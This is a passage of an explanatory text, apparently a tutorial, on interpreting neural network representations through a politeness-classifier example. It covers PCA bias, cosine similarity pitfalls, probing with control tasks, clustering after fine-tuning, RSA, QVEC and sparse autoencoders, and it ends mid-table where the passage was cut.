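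In a reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem comes from not normalising the vectors. If a model's vectors must all have length 1, the arbitrary stretching is no longer possible, and ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by distance. This is a good reason to build the constraint into training. Rescaling the vectors after ordinary training is not enough, because cosine similarity already ignores length. In the example, the cosines would remain 0, −0.98 and 0.98. Even with the constraint, a filter with large weights could give very different scores to two words separated by a small angle.

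### Important features can have little variance

The high-variance directions that PCA keeps may not be the ones that matter most to the network. The experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* tested whether they are, using networks for which the researchers knew the correct computation.

In the simplest experiment, a small network was trained to output two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, even on new data. According to the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

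On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

A network's later weights can amplify a small signal. Suppose one feature moves a representation by ±1 along one axis, and another moves it by ±0.3 along a second axis. The first accounts for 92% of the variance, but if the output weights are 1 and 3.33, both features move their outputs by the same amount.

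The researchers confirmed that the network used the small signal by shifting the hidden layer along the direction associated with each feature. They could flip the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arose because a complex feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned them all. By analogy, a politeness strategy that occurs in few requests could take up little variance even if the classifier handles it well.

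The pattern has exceptions. With Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. In image networks with shortcut connections between layers, trained on pictures of single objects, shape ended up with more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So one can't correct for the bias just by assuming that easy features are always exaggerated.

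The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen reports that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. Networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to one another, despite having learned the same task, than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs.

All these results concern hidden layers, mostly in networks with a separate output for each feature. A politeness classifier has a single output, and its embedding table comes before any hidden layer, so the percentages don't apply to it. But ordinary word vectors also contain useful information in their low-variance directions.

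In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) divided the 300 principal components of pre-trained word vectors into three groups of 100. For each group, they averaged the word vectors in each film-review sentence and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative.

| Components kept | Word2vec variance | Word2vec accuracy | GloVe variance | GloVe accuracy |
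|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100% | 77.7% | 100% | 75.7% |
| First 100 | 62.8% | 74.3% | 52.9% | 70.7% |
| Middle 100 | 22.1% | 72.9% | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Last 100 | 15.1% | 71.4% | 10.0% | 67.6% |

Random word vectors gave 61.7% accuracy. For word2vec, the last 100 components contain less than a quarter of the variance of the first 100, but using them instead lowers accuracy by only three points. For GloVe, the middle group of components gives higher accuracy than the first. It also did so on a second sentiment dataset, though the middle groups of word2vec and of fastText, a third set of vectors, did not.

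Removing dimensions with PCA makes sentiment classification less accurate, though sometimes only slightly. Going from 300 dimensions to 200 lowered accuracy on film reviews by 1.1 points for both word2vec and GloVe. *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (Chen, Perozzi and colleagues, 2013) reports larger losses from PCA with four older sets of vectors. Its tasks included sorting 6,923 words by positive or negative connotation, but it gives average results that don't isolate sentiment. Keeping every coordinate but reducing it to its sign caused a loss of at most 7%. This suggests that the useful information was spread over many coordinates rather than concentrated in a few large ones.

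Raunak and colleagues also looked for grammatical information in single components. They represented each word by its coordinate on one component and tried to predict properties of a sentence's grammatical structure from the average over its words. The components averaged 6.7% accuracy on a task with 20 possible answers, where guessing gives 5%, and 18.4% on a task with eight, where guessing gives 12.5%. Accuracy didn't rise or fall with a component's variance, and the best component on each task came from the last 100. Each component contains very little of this information, so the lack of a trend is better evidence than where the best component falls. Several politeness strategies depend on grammar, and these results give no reason to expect the first two components to capture them.

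### Word frequency and dominant dimensions

Two words may be close in the full space for reasons unrelated to politeness, such as how often they occur. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) note in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* that the direction of greatest variance in the embedding tables of their small language models typically corresponded roughly to word frequency. For a language model trained only on English, a linear model accounted for 93% of the variation in frequency among words it hadn't been fitted to. On a plot of such vectors, "could" and "what" might be neighbours mainly because both are common.

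Frequency also affects cosine similarity in models whose vectors depend on the sentence. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (2022) compares pairs of uses in which a word has the same meaning. In a regression on 2,710 pairs that controlled for the word's number of senses, each doubling of its frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower. At that rate, the cosine between two uses of a word would be about 0.1 lower than for a word a thousand times rarer, even though the meaning is the same within each pair.

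In the upper layers of transformers, a few coordinates can determine nearly all the similarities between word vectors. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia text. In two layers of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for 99% or more of the average similarity.

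They then removed the largest coordinates to see whether the same pairs remained similar. After one coordinate was removed from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities accounted for only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones. In word2vec, they still accounted for 98.8% after five coordinates were removed, and BERT's embedding table was similarly robust. Large coordinates therefore hardly affect a plot of word2vec vectors or of BERT's embedding table, but they can make comparisons in the upper layers unreliable.

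Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The dominant coordinates' values were strongly related to a word's position in the text and to punctuation. Rescaling all the coordinates to a common scale brought the similarities closer to human judgements. Ethayarajh's earlier results on how much BERT's vectors depend on context were very sensitive to these coordinates, so those results may partly reflect a few unusual coordinates rather than the whole vector.

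The politeness labels are a third possible cause, since they push "thanks" and "hi" in the same direction. If the two words end up close together, the network may have one filter for polite words in general, or separate filters for Gratitude and Greeting that push in similar directions, and the distance between the words does not show which.

### Explanations found after the fact

This many possible causes could explain almost any arrangement of words. Aubakirova and Bansal discuss eleven words, which form 55 pairs. If each pair had a 10% probability of a noticeable change in distance by chance alone, we would expect five or six such changes, all open to interpretation.

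A visible pattern is poor evidence of how a classifier decides. The two elephants in the digit network's activations are much clearer than any pattern on the politeness plot, but they have no connection with recognising digits.

Finding a real feature in a trained network also does not show that training created it. In the experiment with 32 inputs, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an *untrained* network with at least 98% accuracy. Anyone who examined only the trained network would probably conclude that training had created the feature.

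An explanation can pass a test and still be incomplete. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers simplified a transformer by keeping only the main components of some of its internal vectors. The simplified model was accurate on familiar kinds of text, which seemed to confirm that those components contained what mattered. But it failed to generalise properly to harder test sets, where the original model may have been using subtler features that the simplification had removed.

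The shuffled-label control can also guard against this kind of reading. The researcher hides the real plot among plots from networks trained on shuffled labels, then asks someone who hasn't seen any of them to pick the one that best separates polite words from impolite ones. Picking the real plot would show that the labels affected the vectors, but not how the network uses them.

### What the movement of word vectors can show

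A defender of before-and-after plots could fairly object that training starts from particular vectors and changes them by particular steps, and that nobody multiplies a trained network by an arbitrary matrix.

In the "thanks" and "hi" example, training could not have produced the tenfold stretch while the filter stayed at (1, 0). Gradient descent moves a word's vector only in the direction of the filter's weights, so neither word's second coordinate would change. The gap between the words on the second axis must therefore come from pre-training, and any movement along the first axis must come from the labelled data. This makes the change in a vector better evidence about training than its final position.

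The direction in which training moves a word vector depends partly on the arbitrary scale of its starting coordinates. A filter with weights (1, 0.5) pushes a word along (1, 0.5). If the second coordinate starts out stretched tenfold and the filter is adjusted to (1, 0.05), the network's initial outputs are identical, but the push is now along (1, 0.05), which corresponds to (1, 0.005) on the original scale. Two networks that give identical outputs for every request before training can thus move the same word in different directions on the same data. How well word2vec fits its data doesn't determine which of these scales its vectors have.

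Theoretical work also gives reason to expect that some networks' similarities will reflect their task. Braun and colleagues studied networks with two linear layers and found that the solutions that best tolerate small random errors in the weights all have small hidden representations and small output weights. In these solutions, the training data completely determine the similarities between inputs. Neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs guaranteed this. If training favours small numbers, as many researchers think it does, similarities may be less arbitrary than the matrix argument implies. It is unknown how far this applies to a CNN that starts from word2vec vectors.

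Lampinen likewise doesn't conclude that studying representations is useless, since the easy feature that dominated the plots did affect the network's answers. The risk is that researchers will treat what is easy to find as everything the network does. Causal tests carry the same risk if researchers apply them only to features that PCA has already revealed.

Several inferences from exact distances and movements therefore survive, provided that they stay modest.

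| Observation | What one can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A word's vector moved, with no weight decay | The word affected the training loss at some point | Whether the finished network relies on it |
| Polite words separated from impolite ones more than with shuffled labels | The labels influenced the arrangement | Whether the network distinguishes individual strategies |
| Two words are very close and every filter's weights are small | The filters give them similar scores | Whether they share a feature that people would recognise |
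| Words from one strategy moved together | The network may have learned the strategy, which is worth testing | Whether shared labels or shared contexts explain the movement |
| Words from one strategy did not move together | Training did not gather them in the embedding table | Whether the filters detect the strategy anyway |

Multiplying the vectors by **A** still preserves some of their properties. If two words have identical vectors, their vectors stay identical, and a network that takes only the vectors as input can't distinguish the words. Words on a straight line stay on a straight line. If a flat boundary separates the words of one strategy from all the others before the multiplication, another flat boundary separates them afterwards, however much the distances have changed.

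## Measuring whether a feature can be read from a learned representation

A probe usually tests for a flat boundary, such as one between the Gratitude words and all others. It is less arbitrary than a distance because such a boundary still exists after any invertible linear change to the vectors. A probe also works on layers that combine several words, where a network would have to detect most of the politeness strategies.

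### How a probe works

To find out whether the politeness CNN's pooled numbers contain Gratitude, a researcher would take five steps.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights can't change.
2. Run requests through it and save the 225 numbers that max pooling produces for each one.
3. Label each request 1 if the 2013 detector finds Gratitude in it and 0 if not.
4. Train a small model on some of the requests to predict this label from the 225 numbers.
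5. Measure how often its predictions are right on the remaining requests.

The usual small model is linear. It gives Gratitude the probability

1/(1 + exp(−(**a** · **h** + *b*)))

where **h** is the list of saved numbers, and **a** and *b* are the only things the probe learns. It answers "yes" when **a** · **h** + *b* is above zero, so its boundary is flat. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more layers of non-linear units in between and can find curved boundaries.

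If one request in ten contains Gratitude, always answering "no" is already right 90% of the time.

The choice of test data matters too, especially when probing the embedding table. If "thanks" is in both the training and the test data, the probe can memorise its vector, even if the table is random. If a probe trained on "thanks" and "grateful" recognises "appreciate", it must have found something that the vectors share. This stricter test needs strategies with long word lists, since a list of three or four words leaves almost nothing to test on.

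### Untrained networks and simple baselines

A probe can be very accurate even on a layer that was never trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first context layer and 96.6% accurate on its second. On a version whose context layer had random weights, accuracy was still 96.3%.

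A feature can sometimes be read from an untrained network because the input already marks it. In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) tested whether 78 substructures defined by chemists could be read from networks that take molecules as strings of letters. Networks with random weights already represented rings well in their first layer, probably because the notation writes the atoms of aromatic rings, one common type, in lower case.

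A baseline that uses only surface information serves a similar purpose. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) compares probes with classifiers that saw only weighted counts of words and word pieces. The task was to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "what", a distinction close to the Direct question strategy. In English the best probe reached 97.3% and the better count-based classifier 83.6%, so the network's vectors made information available that the counts missed. In Arabic the count-based classifier did better, with 97.4% against 85.7%, possibly because Arabic often marks yes-or-no questions with an unambiguous particle.

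### Random labels

A flexible probe may learn the task by itself and use the network's vectors only to look up which word it is dealing with. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

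selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not consistently help, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

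Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy than its first but higher selectivity, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The untrained layer's selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has learned about grammar.

Selectivity attributes success on the random tags to the probe alone, but a representation that preserves word identity helps with any task that depends on the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes in that study, although another test there had pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity is therefore best interpreted as a sign that we can't tell what the probe is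 relying on, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, interprets it.

For some features, low selectivity is almost unavoidable. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, or dictionary word, such as "walk" for "walked". In the early layers of English models, linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate, yet their selectivity was near zero. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the form "walked" practically determines the lexeme "walk", so a probe that can recognise the form can learn the correct label and a randomly assigned one equally well.

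Gratitude has the same problem, because it is mainly a list of words. A more useful control would be a set of fake strategies, each a random list of words about as common as those that express gratitude. The researcher would train a separate probe to detect each list in whole requests. If the probes detected the fake strategies as easily as Gratitude, the network would only record which words occurred. If Gratitude were much easier to detect, the network would represent it differently from a random list of words, though perhaps only because Gratitude is linked with the polite label.

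Random labels can also rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For politeness, the equivalent control would shuffle the Gratitude labels among requests of the same length.

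Features with numerical values need a different formula. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

1 − (error on the real values / error on shuffled values)

A probe with an error of 0.2 on the real values and 0.5 on shuffled values scores 0.6, and a probe that does no better on the real values than on shuffled ones scores 0. Kokot and Poelman use the same formula but call the result selectivity. For classification, they divide the gain in accuracy over the control by the control accuracy, whereas Hewitt and Liang report the gain itself. A probe with 90% accuracy on real labels and 50% on shuffled ones therefore has a selectivity of 0.8 in Kokot and Poelman's study and 40 percentage points in Hewitt and Liang's.

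### Sixty-eight hand-crafted features before and after fine-tuning

*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) probed BERT for a whole set of hand-crafted features before and after training it on a labelled task. BERT is now several generations old, but the design comes close to what the politeness plot would have needed.

Their 68 features describe sentences and include sentence length, the ratio of distinct words to all words, the share of each part of speech, the depth of the parse tree, and whether the subject comes before the verb. The researchers ran 23,943 English sentences through BERT, which places a marker before the first word, and took the marker's vector from each of the twelve layers. They then used a linear model to predict the value of each feature from these vectors.

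They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values put the sentences in the correct order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the correct one. Since many features depend on sentence length, they used each feature's correlation with length as a baseline.

| Features | BERT, average over layers | Sentence length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness | 0.78 | 0.23 |
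| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Order of subject, verb and object | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Shape of the parse tree | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| All 68 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

BERT's vectors clearly contain information beyond sentence length, though they add little about the shape of the parse tree. It is less clear whether pre-training put this information there, because Miaschi and colleagues did not probe an untrained BERT or use random labels. Their baseline also used only sentence length, a single number, while the probe could combine all 768 numbers in a BERT vector.

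They then fine-tuned BERT on ten tasks unrelated to measuring grammar. In each, the network read one English sentence from an essay written for an English test and had to decide whether the writer's native language was Italian or one other language. Accuracy ranged from 70.0% when the other language was Spanish to 85.7% when it was Korean. Always giving the more common answer would have scored between 51% and 59%.

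After fine-tuning, the probes did worse on nearly all the features, mainly in the upper layers. The losses were largest for Spanish, French and German, which were also the hardest to tell from Italian. In the last layer of the Spanish model, the correlation fell by 0.20 for the ratio of distinct words to all words and by 0.06 for parse depth. In the Korean model, the correlations fell by 0.08 and 0.01. Most of these changes are uncertain, since even for Spanish, Miaschi and colleagues mark fewer than a third of the losses as statistically significant.

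Training a classifier therefore doesn't necessarily make hand-crafted features easier to read, even when those features are known to be useful. Miaschi and colleagues chose this task partly because earlier work had found linguistic features very important for it. They suggest that BERT stores task-specific information at the expense of general knowledge about language. However, the vectors of the words themselves may have kept more of that knowledge. BERT classifiers usually base their decision on the marker's vector, so fine-tuning is likely to change that vector most.

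### Do better-encoded features lead to better predictions?

Miaschi and colleagues also split the sentences by whether the fine-tuned model classified them correctly. For well over half of the features, the probe's errors differed significantly between the two groups, and in most of these cases they were smaller for the correctly classified sentences. They conclude that the linguistic information in BERT's representations helps it to classify.

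This is only a correlation, and something else about the sentences, most obviously their length, could cause both results. The correctly classified sentences were three to nine words longer on average. Many of the features are shares, such as the percentage of words that are verbs, and shares vary less in longer sentences. If each word has a 15% chance of being a verb, the share typically deviates from 15% by 11 percentage points in a ten-word sentence and by 8 in a twenty-word sentence. A model that did not use BERT and always predicted 15% would therefore have about half the squared error on twenty-word sentences that it has on ten-word ones.

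To check for an effect of length, the researchers trained a model to predict the features from length alone. It did slightly worse on the correctly classified sentences (for Arabic, a correlation of 0.226 against 0.248). But they used rank correlation for this check and squared error for the main comparison, so the check doesn't rule out the effect of averaging.

The link was also at least as strong for probes on the *pre-trained* BERT, which had not yet learned the task. Miaschi and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-trained knowledge predicts later success. But it could equally be that some sentences are easier for both the probe and the classifier. Deciding between these explanations would require changing what the representation encodes about a feature and seeing whether the predictions change.

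### Clusters before and after fine-tuning

Probing requires researchers to choose the features first. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) instead used an algorithm to group the vectors, then compared the groups with known categories.

They collected the vector of every word occurrence in the training sentences, separately for each layer. The algorithm starts with each occurrence as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, until 600 remain. A cluster matches a category if

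(number of its words that belong to the category) / (number of its words) ≥ 0.95

A cluster of 20 words matches "adjective" if 19 of them are adjectives, but not if only 18 are. Clusters with five or fewer distinct words don't count, because a cluster containing just "bad" and "worse" would match too easily.

Under this rule, a cluster of 20 adjectives counts as a match even if thousands of other adjectives are scattered across the rest of the layer, so a match doesn't mean that the network has gathered the whole category in one place.

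Durrani and colleagues compared clusters of learned representations in BERT and two related transformers, XLM-R and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the lower layers kept many of their original clusters, while the top layers kept almost none. Even in the embedding layer, only about half of BERT's clusters matched across the two versions. The share of clusters that matched linguistic categories fell in all three models.

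| Model | Meaning categories, before | After | Phrase types, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| XLM-R | 22.6% | 18.0% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% | 5.3% | 32.6% | 8.2% |

These are averages over all layers. In the final layers of the fine-tuned BERT, fewer than 5% of the clusters still matched a part of speech. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which leaves it less room to keep old information while it learns something new.

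The outcome depended on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from at most 23% to about 84%. So fine-tuning can strengthen a hand-crafted category, at least when that category is the label. In a politeness classifier, however, the label is politeness, and Gratitude is only one of many clues to it.

After fine-tuning, new clusters appeared in the top layers of the sentiment models, each made up of words almost entirely from positive sentences or almost entirely from negative ones. A transformer's upper layers mix information from the whole sentence, so a word's cluster may reflect the sentence's label rather than the word's own sentiment. For example, the vector for "film" in a positive review could join a positive cluster although the word is neutral.

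Durrani and colleagues tested the clusters by putting single words from them in front of other sentences. Words from the most one-sided clusters in the last layer flipped BERT's prediction 43% to 45% of the time and ALBERT's 71% to 77%. Many of these words evidently affect the output, but the researchers don't report how often a randomly chosen word would flip it.

No such clusters appeared for a third task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. That may be because single words decide it less often. The method deals only with words, as Durrani and colleagues point out, so phrases like "could you" would be hard to find. But each occurrence of "please" has its own vector, so the method could separate opening uses from mid-sentence ones, which a plot of the embedding table can't do.

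Researchers disagree about how much linguistic information fine-tuning removes. Durrani and colleagues cite two 2020 studies that also found changes in the upper layers but no wholesale loss of this information.

### What newer models show

Li and Subramani studied 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, that together covered six languages. Besides the lexeme, their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Linear probes were right more than 90% of the time in most layers for every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorising words can't explain the result. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs.

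Inflection could be read almost from the start of pre-training in the two models for which Li and Subramani had intermediate versions. The lexeme became harder to read as pre-training went on, and it was also harder to read in deeper layers.

Their results also include a modern case in which a principal component plot could miss a readable feature. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components together account for over 90% of the variance, because a few coordinates have very large values. These values reach about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Inflection could still be read from those layers, but a plot of the first two components would show little besides the outliers.

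Li and Subramani also moved vectors from one inflection towards another, for instance by adding the average difference between "-ing" forms and "-ed" forms. This usually changed the inflection that the probe predicted. Because they judged success by the probe and not by the words the model then wrote, the experiment again shows that the inflection can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

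For fine-tuning, the best-controlled comparison comes from chemistry. Karnysheva and colleagues probed eight pre-trained models and six with random weights, then fine-tuned them to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fats or in water. Chemists already know which substructures matter for these properties. In the pre-trained models, the representations of substructures that matter for solubility in fats changed more than those of other substructures, and most models represented carboxylic acids, which are particularly informative, better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had much less effect than pre-training, and it again changed mainly the upper layers.

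So fine-tuning can make the features relevant to a task more readable, as one would hope for Gratitude in a politeness classifier. But the effects varied between models and even between substructures of the same kind. Further pre-training that improved the encoding of particular substructures didn't necessarily improve predictions.

Results for language are mixed even when the model is trained to predict the feature itself. Kokot and Poelman fine-tuned their model to recognise question type and compared it with the best probe on the frozen model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 76.4% to 91.1% in Korean but lowered it from 97.3% to 91.8% in English. They suggest that fine-tuning can interfere with information already available from pre-training. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since there were at most 1,400 questions per language.

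### Comparing all features at once

A probe tests one feature at a time, while other methods give a single score for how well a set of vectors matches a whole list of features.

*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) describes two of them. Both start from a table **X** with one column of coordinates per word and a table **S** with one column of linguistic properties per word. The older method, QVEC, pairs each coordinate of the vectors with the property it correlates with best and adds up the correlations. The newer one, QVEC-CCA, uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of coordinates and the weighted sum of properties that agree most closely:

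QVEC-CCA = the largest possible correlation between **X**ᵀ**a** and **S**ᵀ**b**

where **a** and **b** are the two lists of weights.

The four words from the projection example show how QVEC and QVEC-CCA differ. Before training, "thanks" was at (2, 1), "hi" at (−2, 1), "why" at (2, −1) and "what" at (−2, −1), omitting the third coordinate, which was zero. Suppose the only property is politeness, with 1 for the first two words and −1 for the others. Its correlation is 0 with the first coordinate and 1 with the second, so QVEC is 1. If we rotate all the vectors clockwise by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.45 with politeness and QVEC drops to 0.89, although the words' positions relative to each other haven't changed. QVEC-CCA is 1 both times because its weights can undo the rotation.

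Those weights can undo any invertible matrix, so QVEC-CCA avoids the main objection to distances, but it doesn't measure how large a difference is. In this example, training moved the polite and impolite words far apart, but QVEC-CCA was already 1 before training and stayed at 1.

It also reflects only the best match, so a network that represented Gratitude perfectly and the other nineteen strategies not at all would get the top score. With many coordinates and few words, even random vectors score highly. For a single property, random vectors with 300 coordinates would typically reach a correlation of about √(300/3,999), or 0.27, on 4,000 words, and a perfect 1 on 300 words. Shuffling the rows of properties among the words would give the right baseline.

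The result also depends on the quality of the list of properties. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) fills **S** with broad, manually assigned categories of meaning. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) objects that such tables are subjective and that QVEC scores poorly predict performance on practical tasks, but grants that the tested properties are known exactly.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares pairs of items instead of coordinates. For every pair *i* and *j*, one calculates the distance between their vectors and the distance between their lists of features, then correlates the two sets of distances:

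RSA = Spearman correlation of *d*(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ) with *d*(**s**ᵢ, **s**ⱼ) over all pairs

The four words "why", "what", "thanks" and "hi" form six pairs. Only "why" and "what" share a strategy, since both mark a Direct question. They also share a politeness label, as do "thanks" and "hi".

| Pair | Vector distance before | After | Same strategy? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks, hi | 4 | 4 | no | yes |
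| why, what | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| thanks, why | 2 | 6.3 | no | no |
| hi, what | 2 | 6.3 | no | no |
| thanks, what | 4.5 | 7.5 | no | no |
| hi, why | 4.5 | 7.5 | no | no |

Before training, the RSA score is 0 for both strategies and labels. After training, it is 0.55 for strategies and 0.87 for labels. The labels caused all of the movement in this example, and the strategy score rose only because words with the same strategy also have the same label. The higher strategy score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the strategies. An RSA study of a politeness classifier would have to compare strategies within each label, for example by using only pairs of polite words.

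Unlike QVEC-CCA, RSA accounts for the size of differences, so it detects changes that training makes. For the same reason, it also has the problems of distances, and a feature with little variance hardly affects it. Because each word appears in several pairs, the pairs aren't independent. An ordinary significance test assumes they are, so researchers should test significance by shuffling the features among the words instead.

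### Sparse autoencoders

Gratitude need not coincide with any single coordinate of a representation. A sparse autoencoder tries to split each representation **h** into a few active features from a much longer list of candidates. It computes

**z** = *f*(**Eh** + **b**)

where *f* replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the representation as **Dz** + **c**. Training adjusts **E**, **D**, **b** and **c** to make

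‖**h** − (**Dz** + **c**)‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

as small as possible on average. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards keeping most of the numbers in **z** at zero. The columns of **D** have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink **z** and enlarge **D** to avoid the penalty.

The list can be longer than the representation because most features are absent from most texts. Suppose a network represents three strategies in two numbers, with Gratitude in the direction (1, 0), Greeting in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and Direct question in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). Let the rows of **E** and the columns of **D** be these three directions, and let **b** and **c** be zero. A request with Gratitude at strength 2 has the representation (2, 0). Multiplying by **E** gives 2, −1 and −1, and the negative values become zero, so **z** is (2, 0, 0)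 and the autoencoder has found only Gratitude.

The autoencoder is less accurate when features occur together. A request with both Gratitude and Greeting at strength 2 has the representation (1, 1.73). The autoencoder finds the right two features but gives each a strength of 1, so its reconstruction is half the size it should be. If people often write "hi, thanks", training might reduce this error by adding a fourth candidate for the combination. The list of candidates therefore depends on the network, the chosen length of the list, and which features tend to occur together.

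To match the candidates to hand-crafted features, a researcher runs both the autoencoder and the politeness detectors on the same requests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests contain Gratitude, and that one candidate is active in 90 requests, 80 of which contain it. Its precision is 80/90, or 89%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. The usual summary of the two, the F1 score, is

2 × 80 / (90 + 100) ≈ 0.84

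A feature can be present even when the score is low. One candidate might respond only to "thanks for", like one of the clusters in the politeness CNN, and another only to "I appreciate". Each would have perfect precision but poor recall, though several such candidates together may match the strategy well.

A high score can also be a coincidence, because the researcher picks the best of thousands of candidates. Suppose a rare strategy occurs in five of the 1,000 requests, and 16,000 candidates are each active in five requests at random. About three of them will share two requests with the strategy, which gives an F1 score of 0.4 without any real connection. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the candidate on one set of requests and scoring it on another. Running the same search on an untrained network, or with fake strategies, would show how good a match to expect when the network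 has learned nothing about politeness.

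## What accuracy comparisons between feature-based and neural classifiers show

An accuracy comparison uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works even when researchers can't access the network's internal values, which probes and sparse autoencoders require. In the full design, a researcher trains three classifiers on the same labelled texts: one that uses hand-crafted features, a neural one that uses the text itself, and one that uses both. The researcher then tests all three on texts that were not used in training.

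### What the three scores imply

If the third classifier beats the network, the features may hold usable information that the network did not exploit. But combining any two classifiers can raise accuracy a little, because some of their random errors cancel. The researcher can check for this by combining the network with a second network that started from different random values. If adding the features raises accuracy more than adding the second network does, the gain comes from the features.

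If combining the features with the network is no more accurate than the network alone, the features may be useless for the task or redundant with what the network already gets from the text. They are probably useless if, on their own, they predict the label no better than guessing. If they predict it well, they are redundant, though the network may be using something else that predicts the label equally well.

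The comparison can also mislead because it usually changes both the input and the type of model. Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, measured 68 properties of essays, such as sentence length and readability, and gave them to two models. A small neural network labelled 97% of the test essays correctly, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, labelled 95% correctly. The two-point difference comes from the models, since both used the same features. A fair comparison gives the features to a model about as flexible as the neural classifier.

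The politeness study had only the first two classifiers, since Aubakirova and Bansal never added the politeness strategies to their CNN.

### Equal accuracy from different cues

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy without using the same features. Take 100 requests, half of them polite, in which gratitude and greetings tend to occur together:

| The request contains | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
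| Gratitude and a greeting | 35 | 5 |
| Gratitude only | 5 | 5 |
| A greeting only | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 35 |

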